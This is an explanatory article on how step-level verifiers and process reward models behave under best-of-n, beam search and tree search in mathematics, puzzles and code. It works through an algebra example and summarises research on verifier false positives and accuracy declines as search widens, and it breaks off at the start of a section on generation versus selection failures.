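# How step-level verifiers hold up under heavy search in mathematics, logic puzzles and science

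## Step-level verifiers, search, and the difference between formal and informal domains

A large language model usually writes out its solution to a mathematics problem in steps, and any step can be wrong. A common remedy is to have the model (the *generator*) produce many attempts and use a second component to choose among them. A *step-level verifier* judges an attempt step by step. It may be a model trained for the purpose, a prompted general-purpose model, or an ordinary program. A *search procedure* uses these judgements to choose which attempts to continue and which one to return.

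A wider search is more likely to include a correct attempt, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. Which effect is larger depends heavily on the domain. In a *formal domain*, such as computer-checked proof, a program can decide by fixed rules whether a step or solution is valid. In an *informal domain*, a person or model has to judge validity from ordinary language.

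### One equation and four verifiers

One correct solution to the equation 3(x + 2) = x + 10 has four steps: 3x + 6 = x + 10, 2x + 6 = 10, 2x = 4, and x = 2.

Suppose a solver expands 3(x + 2) = x + 10 as 3x + 2 = x + 10, forgetting to triple the 2. The solver then adds the x from the right side to the left instead of subtracting it, which gives 4x + 2 = 10. This leads to 4x = 8 and x = 2, which is the right answer because the two mistakes cancel.

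An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a trained model that gives one score to a complete solution. Developers usually train it on solutions labelled by their final answers, so the careless solution counts as a positive example and a good ORM scores both solutions high. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a trained model that gives each step a score, normally from the problem and the steps so far. A good PRM marks the careless solution down at its first line. A rule-checking program returns verdicts instead of scores, and the verdicts depend on the rule. (The model scores in this table are made-up examples.)

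| Verifier | Correct solution | Careless solution |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| PRM | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.08, 0.11, then unclear |
| Program that compares each line with the line before | valid, valid, valid, valid | invalid, invalid, valid, valid |
| Program that puts x = 2 into the original equation | accept | accept |

The "unclear" entry depends partly on how a correct step is defined, since 4x = 8 does follow from 4x + 2 = 10. PRMs trained on labelled data can avoid this problem if each solution is labelled only with the position of its first error, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes.

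Actual PRMs are much worse at this than the table suggests. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often various PRMs found the error in solutions with right answers but wrong steps. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an early and widely copied model, found it 13.9% of the time on average. The best in the comparison, their own 72-billion-parameter PRM, found it 58.1% of the time.

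### Where the step labels come from

Early PRMs learned from human labels, which are expensive to collect. Uesato and colleagues used such labels in 2022, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which people marked 800,000 steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with Monte Carlo rollouts. From a given step, a model completes the solution several times (eight in the experiments), and a script compares each final answer with the answer key. Under the *hard* rule, the step counts as good if at least one completion reaches the right answer. Under the *soft* rule, its label is the fraction of completions that do.

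For the careless first line, 3x + 2 = x + 10, seven of the eight completions might reason correctly to x = 4 and fail. If the eighth makes another mistake and reaches x = 2, the correct answer, the hard label for this wrong line is "good" and the soft label is 1/8. Conversely, a correct step in a difficult problem gets a zero when the completing model is too weak to finish the solution.

A rollout label estimates the chance that this particular model, continuing from the current step, will reach the right answer, which is different from whether the step is correct. Researchers use the name PRM for models that estimate either one. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score as the probability of success, while *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reserves the term for models of step correctness. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that the two can differ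 even when there is no mistake, because a valid step may leave the remaining problem no easier than before.

A third source of labels is another language model, which reads each step and marks it right or wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, and on choosing the best of eight solutions, graded by final answer.

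| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (average F1) | Choosing among eight (average accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

(F1 here balances catching errors against accepting correct solutions.) The ranking reverses between the two tests. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2, better than any of the three. Still, the reversal makes sense if rollout training teaches a PRM to predict answers, since that is what an answer-graded test measures. It also means that a good best-of-eight result is weak evidence that a PRM can recognise a bad step.

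To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the error was, which removed about 60% of the data. Training on this smaller set gave clearly better results on ProcessBench than training on all the rollout labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, still reports that automatic step labels can be worse than human labels and model judgements. Some groups instead get exact labels from formal tools. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, mention FOVER, whose developers label training steps with the theorem-proving programs Z3 and Isabelle. A PRM trained on these labels is still a learned model, so it can be wrong.

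Developers can also build a step-level verifier without training a model for the task. In the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe a generative verifier, where a developer prompts an ordinary language model to criticise a step and uses the probability that the critique starts with the word "Correct" as the score.

### From step scores to a solution score

To compare whole solutions, a search procedure has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. The usual choices are the minimum, the product and the last score, which can rank the same solutions differently. Suppose one solution gets 0.9 on all four steps, and another gets 0.99, 0.99, 0.7 and 0.99. The minimum ranks the first solution higher (0.9 against 0.7), while the product (0.66 against 0.68) and the last score (0.9 against 0.99) rank the second higher. The product also tends to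 be lower for longer solutions, since every extra step multiplies in another number below 1.

The sensible rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Taking their product or minimum is reasonable if each score is the probability that a step is correct. Multiplying them makes little sense if each is a rollout-style forecast of the final result, because the forecasts overlap and the last one already accounts for all the earlier steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for rollout-trained PRMs, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements. Wang and colleagues, however, ranked solutions by the minimum even though their labels came from rollouts.

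A drawback of the last-score rule is that it makes a PRM work much like an ORM, because the last step usually contains the answer.

### Three ways to search

*Best-of-n* is the simplest procedure. The generator independently writes n complete solutions to the equation, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. Its breadth is n, and it selects once, at the end.

Suppose ten solutions end in x = 2 with a score of 0.8 each, and five end in x = 4 with a score of 0.9 each. Plain best-of-n picks the single highest-scoring solution, so it returns 4. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a weighted variant, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. It returns 2, with a total of 8.0 against 4.5.

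*Beam search* selects among partial solutions after every step. In Snell and colleagues' version, the generator writes N candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the top N/M. The generator then writes M continuations of each, which brings the number back to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four partial solutions each round.

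The breadth of a search depends on how many partial solutions it keeps and how many continuations it tries from each. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, keeps 4 partial solutions and tries 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so the process reward model (PRM) ranks 16, 32 or 48 candidates per round.

On the equation, the first round might contain several correct expansions, 3x + 6 = x + 10, and several wrong ones, 3x + 2 = x + 10. If the PRM scores four wrong ones above every correct one, beam search discards the correct ones. Later rounds can then extend only the wrong equation, which leads to x = 4 unless a second mistake cancels the first. Best-of-n avoids this because it doesn't discard unfinished attempts. But when the PRM's early scores are right, beam search can save a great deal of computation because the generator never finishes the bad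 attempts.

Snell and colleagues also tried *lookahead*, in which the generator continues each candidate for up to k more steps and the PRM scores the result. They count a lookahead search as using N × (k + 1) samples, compared with N for the other two methods.

*Tree search* branches at intermediate steps and can go back to a branch it left earlier. The best-known form is *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo made famous. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe a cycle of four phases. The search walks down the tree from the bare equation, choosing a branch at each fork (selection). It has the generator add new steps at the end of that path (expansion), plays the solution forward to estimate how well it turns out (simulation), and passes the result back up to every step on the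 path (backpropagation). At each fork s, it picks the step a with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where Q(s,a) is the estimated future reward of the step, N(s) is the number of visits to the fork, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried that step, and c sets the taste for exploration. Say the search has passed the first fork ten times, eight times through one expansion with an average result of 0.6 and twice through another with 0.3. With c = 1 the totals are about 1.14 and 1.37, so the neglected branch goes next in spite of its poorer record.

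Breadth is harder to measure in MCTS, because neither the number of simulations nor the number of branches at each fork shows how many distinct ideas the search has tried. For example, "3x + 6 = x + 10" and "Expanding the bracket, we get 3x + 6 = x + 10" are the same step, but they are separate branches with separate visit counts. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a case from a real search in which a reworded copy of an approach already tried eight times earned the same exploration bonus as a different approach. They also prove a result for a simplified one-step choice in which every inferior option comes in m equivalent versions. Counting those versions separately leads, in the long run, to m times as much loss from exploring bad options as counting them together. Sampling has a similar weakness, since sixteen sampled solutions to the equation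 above are unlikely to use sixteen different methods.

### Guide and final check

A verifier can act as a *guide*, which only decides where the search goes next, or as a *final check*, which decides whether to accept a finished solution. *CORE* (2026) defines these roles separately. One verifier works during the search and may return "unknown" for a step, while a function called FinalCheck evaluates only complete solutions.

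The PRM that overrates 3x + 2 = x + 10 could lead the search to x = 4. If a program then substitutes 4 into the original equation, it gets 18 on one side and 14 on the other and rejects the answer. The search tries again, or runs out of budget and returns nothing. The PRM has wasted computation, and the search may have missed a solution that a better PRM would have found, but it doesn't return a wrong answer. If the PRM chose the final answer without the program's check, the search would return 4.

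With an exact final check, success depends on *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that any one sample is correct. For p = 0.05 and k = 64, this is 96%. Without an exact check, a correct solution may well be among the 64 but not be selected.

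A PRM that guides search can also end up serving as the final check. *GPRM* (2026) tests one PRM in both roles. In the first test, the PRM scores eight complete solutions, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. In the second, it picks each step from eight candidates, and the last step gives the answer. No separate verifier checks that answer, so the PRM's mistakes affect the result directly, as they do in the first test.

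A learned model can also serve as a deliberate final check, and its two kinds of error then have very different consequences. In the olympiad system of *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a panel of models reads each natural-language proof, and the search stops when the panel accepts one. A false acceptance therefore ends work on the problem with an invalid proof. A false rejection mostly causes delay, because the proof usually stays among the candidates for improvement and can still be submitted as a fallback. For this reason, the developers required all sixteen judgements to be favourable, which makes false acceptances rarer, though the panel can still err.

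### Degrees of formality

Domains don't divide cleanly into those with an exact checker and those without, mainly because a checker can verify one property exactly and be unable to detect another.

A program that checks each line of algebra against the previous one will accept the step from 3x + 6 = x + 10 to 3x + 7 = x + 11. The step is valid but does not help solve for x, and a search could use its whole budget on such steps, all of them certified. The search also needs a way to judge whether a step helps, and there may be no efficient way to do this even when the final answer can be checked exactly.

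*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this precise with circuit satisfiability, the problem of finding true/false inputs that make a logic circuit output "true". Checking a full set of inputs is easy because you can just run the circuit, but deciding whether a partial set can still be completed is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. So even in a fully formal domain, a learned model or a rule of thumb will often guide the search.

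Execution checks can miss a different kind of error, in which the calculation is correct but doesn't fit the problem. Xiao and Zhu describe a set-up where the generator writes a step as a small Python script, and the step passes if the script runs and produces a valid output. A script that starts from 3x + 2 = x + 10 runs without error even if that is the wrong equation for the problem.

An answer key checks even less. It ignores the reasoning, so a careless solution passes if its final answer is correct. Keys also cover fewer questions than one might expect. *CAPE* (2025) cites an analysis in which only 60.3% of mathematical problems and 45.4% of complex questions from several fields had single-term numerical answers that rules could verify. In most benchmark experiments, the experimenter uses the key to grade whatever the search returns, but the search itself has no access to it. A science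 question with an answer key can therefore be easy to grade and still leave the PRM to make the final choice.

Many systems combine the two kinds of verifier. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) first uses a symbolic program that takes little compute to discard invalid steps, then scores the remaining steps with a learned PRM. If 30% of candidate steps fail the symbolic test, the PRM has 30% fewer steps to score, and the paper proposes using the saved compute to widen the search. This improves efficiency, and the program removes one class of error entirely. But every choice among the remaining steps still depends on the learned PRM, and a wider search gives it more candidates to score incorrectly.

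## Why choosing the best-scored candidate magnifies a verifier's errors

The simplest verifier to analyse returns only pass or fail. Suppose a share p of the generator's solutions to a problem are correct, and the verifier passes correct solutions at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. A wrong solution that passes is a *false positive*. If the search returns a solution that passed, the chance that it is correct is

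$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one solution passes, but it doesn't change the proportion of passing solutions that are correct.

Suppose 30% of sampled solutions are correct (p = 0.3), and the verifier passes 90% of correct solutions (a = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1). Out of 100 solutions, 27 correct ones and 7 wrong ones pass, so about 79% of the passing solutions are correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a search returns a correct solution after n samples, if it picks at random among the passing solutions and counts as a failure when none pass. That chance is 79% times the chance that at least one sample passes (here 1 − 0.66^n), so it can't exceed 79% however large n is.

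| Samples | At least one is correct (coverage) | Search returns a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 79% |

Rare verifier errors matter most on the hardest problems. The 79% ceiling is for a verifier that passes a tenth of all wrong solutions, but even a much stricter verifier can have a lower ceiling when correct solutions are rare. Suppose a verifier passes every correct solution and only one wrong solution in a million. On a problem where one sample in 100,000 is correct, about 91% of the passing solutions are correct. On a problem where one in ten million is correct, the figure is about 9%. A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by a/b, which is a million here, but on the harder problem those odds start at about one to ten million.

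These false positives are also hard to notice in advance. Iyengar proves that they can lower the success rate by at most n × b, where n is the number of samples per problem and b is the chance that a sample is wrong but passes. With 1,000 samples per problem, this checker's loophole would lower the success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the checker would look flawless in a benchmark run of that size. On the one-in-ten-million problem, the search needs about 900,000 samples on average before anything passes, and what passes is usually wrong.

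### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, are a convenient way to measure this ceiling. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has an extended version with many more tests, so the original tests could serve as the verifier and the extended ones as the ground truth. For each model, they sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

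The incorrect programs that passed the original tests mostly had ordinary bugs. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution converted decimals to integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program failed on an empty list, which the original tests didn't include.

Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For some of the weaker models, the highest accuracy they could have reached with unlimited sampling against those tests was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

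Iyengar reanalysed the released programs and found that the original HumanEval tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, but only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Stroebl and colleagues. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which is b in the formula above, while Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. GPT-4o's wrong programs pass the tests more often, but it writes fewer of them. For illustration, if a = 1, a model with p = 0.9 and b = 0.31 has a ceiling of 97%, and a model with p = 0.1 and b = 0.015 has a ceiling of 88%.

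This also means that b does not belong to the verifier alone. Anyone who changes the generator has to measure it again.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those returned rises with the number of attempts. This happens even though each sample is independent of the ones before it, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that a sample is correct, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. Suppose also that the tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. After one attempt per task, about 6% of all passing programs are wrong, because nearly all of them come from the easy half. With unlimited attempts, every task gets a passing program, including the hard ones, where 83% of passing programs are wrong. The overall share of wrong programs is then about 42%.

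Extra sampling isn't harmful as long as a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, because the success rate flattens out but doesn't fall. If wrong answers carry a penalty, stopping early can be better. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. At a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The error share rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gently for the Code Llama models, a difference they could not explain.

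### From a pass mark to the highest score

Best-of-n returns whichever candidate the verifier scores highest, with no fixed pass mark. As n grows, the winning score tends to rise, and so does the risk that the candidate won because of a scoring error. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) connect this problem to a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used best-of-n with an imperfect reward model and found that true quality fell once n passed a certain size.

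Dalal and colleagues try to predict where that point lies for beam search. In their model, the score of candidate i is its true quality plus noise:

$$R_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with the same standard deviation σ for every candidate. The pool contains one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones, and the correct one is better by a margin Δ.

The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, which is zero on average. Its strongest rival is the highest scorer among n − 1 wrong candidates, and the largest of n − 1 draws is well above zero. For large n it averages about σ√(2 log(n−1)), using the natural logarithm. Setting this bonus equal to Δ and solving for n gives the largest pool that the theory considers useful:

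$$\hat{n} = 1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The next table gives n̂ for several values of Δ/σ. The last two columns compare picking the top-scored candidate with picking one at random from a pool of size n̂. These columns are not in the paper but follow from the same assumptions.

| Δ/σ | Useful pool n̂ | Top score is the correct candidate | Random pick is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
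| 1 | about 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 2 | about 8 | 71% | 13% |
| 3 | about 91 | 69% | 1.1% |
| 4 | about 2,982 | 67% | 0.03% |

The formula is very sensitive to the scorer's quality. Raising Δ/σ from 2 to 4 increases the useful pool from 8 candidates to nearly 3,000.

But the last two columns pose a problem for the theory. n̂ is supposed to mark the point beyond which search does harm, yet at that point the top-scored candidate is still correct about two times in three. In the bottom row, by comparison, a randomly picked candidate would be correct about once in 3,000 tries.

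The approximation is part of the problem, since it puts the bonus for 100 wrong candidates at 3.0σ when the exact average is about 2.5σ. The larger problem is that the model fixes the number of correct candidates at one. Every candidate added as n grows is therefore wrong, so accuracy has to fall. The model also implies that a pool of one always succeeds, because it contains only the correct candidate, whereas real single-sample decoding sometimes fails. A real generator produces correct candidates at some rate, so a larger pool contains more of them.

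The table below compares the two assumptions for a weak scorer with Δ/σ = 1, for which n̂ is about 3. In the right-hand column, each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being correct.

| Candidates | Exactly one is correct | Each is correct with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 34% | 29% |
| 100 | 8% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 71% |

Dalal and colleagues describe the assumption as the hardest case for beam search, since having several correct candidates would make it more likely that one survives. They conclude that the width they calculate, n̂, is a lower bound on the safe width. They add that beam search keeps several candidates, so a correct one can survive without having the top score. These are fair reasons to treat n̂ as conservative. However, Dalal and colleagues also say that performance should degrade just above n̂, which doesn't follow from a lower bound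 on the safe width.

The rise in the right-hand column follows from a general result. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if candidates are independent draws and the noise is Gaussian and unrelated to quality, the expected true quality of the best-of-n choice never falls as n grows, however large the noise is. A larger pool produces higher winning scores, and under these conditions a higher score is always better evidence of quality. In the example with Δ/σ = 1 and 10% correct, a candidate that scores 1σ above the average wrong candidate is correct with probability 15%. At 3σ the probability is 58%, and at 5σ it is 91%.

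The bonus that Dalal and colleagues describe does make the winning candidate's score overstate its quality, but it isn't enough to make accuracy fall. In some of their experiments, accuracy did fall as beam width increased, so something other than equal Gaussian noise must have contributed.

### Precision at the top

For accuracy to fall as n grows, the very highest scorers have to be wrong more often than the candidates just below them. Suppose a generator's solutions to a problem fall into three score bands:

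| Score band | Share of all solutions | Correct within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1% | 40% |
| Middle | 19% | 90% |
| Bottom | 80% | 25% |

Overall, 37.5% of the solutions are correct. The verifier is decent by most measures, and its one defect affects only the top band, which holds 1% of the solutions. But best-of-n selects from that band whenever at least one of the n samples falls in it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 100.

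| n | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n accuracy | 38% | 78% | 80% | 58% | 40% |

As more candidates are sampled, accuracy first rises because the winner is less likely to come from the bottom band, then falls as more winners come from the top band. In the limit, accuracy equals the *precision at the top*, the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores. Iyengar proves this for scores in general. Precision at the top is the counterpart of the pass/fail ceiling, but it depends on a small and possibly unusual group rather than an average over everything that passes. Accuracy can also approach it from above, whereas success with a pass/fail verifier can only rise towards its ceiling.

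Choosing the top-scored answer is more accurate than picking among accepted answers on some sets of problems and less accurate on others. Iyengar compared the two methods using Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, taking the top Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy, against about 81% for picking among answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, taking the top Weaver score gave about 43%, against 46–49% for a single judge call.

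Wrong solutions can collect at the top for several reasons, one of which is that their scores vary more than those of correct solutions. Suppose that half of all solutions are correct, that correct ones score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A solution that scores 1 is then correct with probability 69%. At a score of 4 the probability is only 14%, because 4 is three standard deviations above the average for correct solutions but only two above the average for wrong ones. Gui and colleagues show that this kind of noise can make best-of-n perform worse than random selection, even though each score's error is Gaussian.

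Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, has a milder effect. A very high score is almost no evidence of quality, because an extreme error is about as likely to inflate the score of a wrong solution as that of a correct one. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy rises at first, then eventually drifts back to that of a random pick.

A verifier can also be consistently wrong about a common mistake. If a PRM gives 0.95 to every solution that makes a certain slip and 0.9 to every correct one, the top-scored solution will be wrong whenever any candidate makes that slip, even though the scores contain no noise. Different verifiers may well share such errors. Iyengar looked at about 11,000 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

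To measure the problem, Gui and colleagues rank each prompt's candidates by score and plot the share of correct answers at each rank. This curve determines best-of-n accuracy for every n. If the share of correct answers never falls as scores rise, accuracy never falls as n grows. Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect the curve. They summarize the curve with the *tail excess*, the accuracy of the top-ranked candidates minus the accuracy of all candidates. When the tail excess is negative, the top-ranked candidates are less likely to be correct than a randomly chosen one.

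You can tell from the sign of the tail excess whether heavy selection beats no selection, but you need the whole curve to tell whether it beats moderate selection. In the three-band example, the tail excess of the top 1% is +2.5 percentage points (40% minus 37.5%), yet going from 20 samples to 500 halves the accuracy.

Gui and colleagues applied the test to 13 trained reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidates per prompt, and treated the four highest-scored candidates as the tail. Six of the 65 combinations had a negative tail excess, all on the code benchmark MBPP+ and none on mathematics, science questions, general knowledge or instruction following. Performance clearly rose and then fell with only one of these six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, peaking at two candidates and dropping 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, performance fell from the start, by 17 points in the worst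 case.

They also ran a larger test in mathematics, with four reward models and 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem. When the reward models were given the question and answer in the normal format, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline as the number of candidates grew. When a reward model called Tulu was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and fell by 6 points by 256, a statistically supported decline. The change of format may have caused part of it.

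This is good evidence that declines are uncommon in best-of-n at moderate sizes. It doesn't extend to much larger searches, since a defect in the top thousandth of scores has little effect until n is in the hundreds. All of these reward models also scored whole answers, whereas a PRM that guides a beam search has to rank unfinished solutions many times per problem.

### Selecting again at every step

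Beam search adds the danger already seen with the equation, that one round of bad scores discards every correct partial solution for good.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this for a PRM with both noise and bias. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. Taken literally, that covers nearly every partial solution, since a later step can always correct an earlier one, so the analysis makes more sense if "viable" means reasonably likely to succeed. A search that keeps one candidate per step can fail at a step because the generator produced no viable continuation, or because a dead end outscored all the viable ones. Extra candidates reduce the first risk but add dead ends that might score highly by luck. Weak generators are more prone to both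 failures because they produce few viable continuations and many dead ends.

The objection to Dalal and colleagues' theory applies here too. If each candidate has the same fixed probability of being viable and the PRM's only fault is Gaussian noise of equal variance in every score, more candidates per step improve the choice on average. Extra candidates make the choice worse only if the PRM is biased towards certain dead ends or has some other fault that makes its highest scores unreliable.

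Even when each individual choice is good, the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. The search has to keep a viable candidate at every step, so the survival rates multiply. With a 2% chance of losing all viable candidates at each step, the search survives 20 steps 67% of the time. With a 5% chance, it survives only 36% of the time. A wider beam helps. If the beam holds four candidates, the search loses the last viable one only when four dead ends outscore every viable candidate. Joo and Klabjan show that this lowers the risk without removing it. If the PRM overrates a common mistake, the search can easily produce four dead ends that all make it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls this build-up of errors "error amplification" and proposes backtracking as a remedy.

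He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. The score there is the generator's own probability for the text so far, estimated from samples, rather than a PRM's score. They construct a problem in which the right next token has a probability of 1/C at every step, and prove that beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time unless it draws more than C²/16 samples per step. For C = 50, that means more than 156 samples, although 50 would produce the right token once on average. The extra samples are needed because a very rare token that turns up once in N samples gets an estimated probability of 1/N, far above its true value, and enough of these overestimated tokens can push the right one out of the beam.

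The construction is artificial because it needs a vocabulary of far more than six million tokens, and language models typically have a few hundred thousand at most. But when the unit of search is a whole reasoning step, the number of possible continuations is enormous, so the mechanism may be more relevant there than one would expect from the token-level numbers.

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, directly measured how much wrong pruning harms search. They used 3-SAT puzzles, in which the solver had to set each of 50 variables to true or false to satisfy a list of three-part conditions. They gave the solver a perfect checker that could tell whether a partial assignment could still be completed into a solution, then corrupted its verdicts at random.

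| Error rate | Solved when the checker rejects good states | Solved when the checker passes dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 17.4% | 100% |

Without the look-ahead checker, the solver scored 50.8%. So a checker that wrongly rejected 20% of good states barely helped, and one that wrongly rejected 30% was much worse than using no checker.

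Passing wrong solutions was the whole problem at the start of this section, but the right-hand column shows no damage from passing dead ends. This is because the solver here can backtrack and stops only at an assignment that satisfies every condition. Passing a dead end therefore only slows the solver down, whereas rejecting a good state cuts off every solution beyond it.

If the checker wrongly rejects a share α of good states, a solution path with M decision points survives with probability (1 − α)^M. The puzzles had about 20 decision points per path, so at α = 10% a given path survives only 12% of the time. The solver did much better because most puzzles had more than one path to a solution. Where there is only one, keeping it with 90% probability requires an α of about 0.5% over 20 decisions and about 0.1% over 100.

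## Beam search on school and competition mathematics

Beam search on ordinary mathematics problems usually lacks two protections that the puzzle solver had. The solver could backtrack from a dead end, and it stopped only when it found an assignment that met every condition.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect of widening the beam. They generated solutions with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, open models with about seven billion parameters each. The problems came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems in five levels of difficulty.

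The study trained two kinds of verifier. The PRM learned from the Math-Shepherd step labels, while the *outcome-supervised value model* (OVM) learned only from complete solutions and whether their final answers were right. Unlike a typical ORM, an OVM also scores partial solutions, by predicting whether they will end in the right answer.

After each step, the beam search kept b partial solutions, with b between 1 and 32, and generated eight continuations of each. Yu and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes b complete solutions independently, without guidance from a verifier. Both methods produce b solutions, but beam search generates about eight times as much text, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

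They measured coverage. This table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. In the two "unfamiliar" rows, the training data for the generator and verifier left out that row's level.

| Problems | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths | OVM, 1 path | OVM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
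| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Unfamiliar Level 4 | +8.1 | −46.1 | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Unfamiliar Level 5 | +5.0 | −39.1 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

In every row, beam search is ahead with one path and behind with 32. The pattern is milder on GSM8K, where PRM-guided search starts more than 20 points ahead, is behind by the time it reaches 16 paths, and trails by about 5 points at 32.

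Beam search's coverage rose with b, so a beam of 32 didn't solve fewer problems than a beam of 1, but repeated sampling's coverage rose much faster.

The losses are generally larger on harder problems, though this partly reflects how far beam search can fall behind at each level. On Level 1, beam search still solves most problems, so it can't trail by much. On Level 5, even 32 independent samples probably miss many problems, which limits the possible gap and may explain why the PRM's deficit shrinks slightly between Levels 4 and 5. Unfamiliar problems clearly widened the OVM's deficit (from −23.9 to −32.8 on Level 5) but made little difference to the PRM's (−37.8 to −39.1).

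The OVM's better results don't show that outcome training is better in general, because the generators for the two verifiers learned from different solutions and so had different baselines. Yu and colleagues also noticed that the Math-Shepherd data was noisy and lacked labels for some steps, which they suspect hurt the PRM's results.

A second experiment fixed the beam at eight paths and increased the number of candidates per round. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell. This is more direct evidence that selection itself can do harm, because the number of finished solutions stayed the same. Random noise of the same size in every score would not be expected to cause a decline, so either the verifiers systematically overrated certain wrong steps, or the eight selected paths became more alike as the number of candidates grew.

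### Failures of generation and failures of selection

Yu and colleagues ran OVM-guided search with eight paths and 64 candidates per round to find out how often it failed because of the generator and how often because of the verifier.

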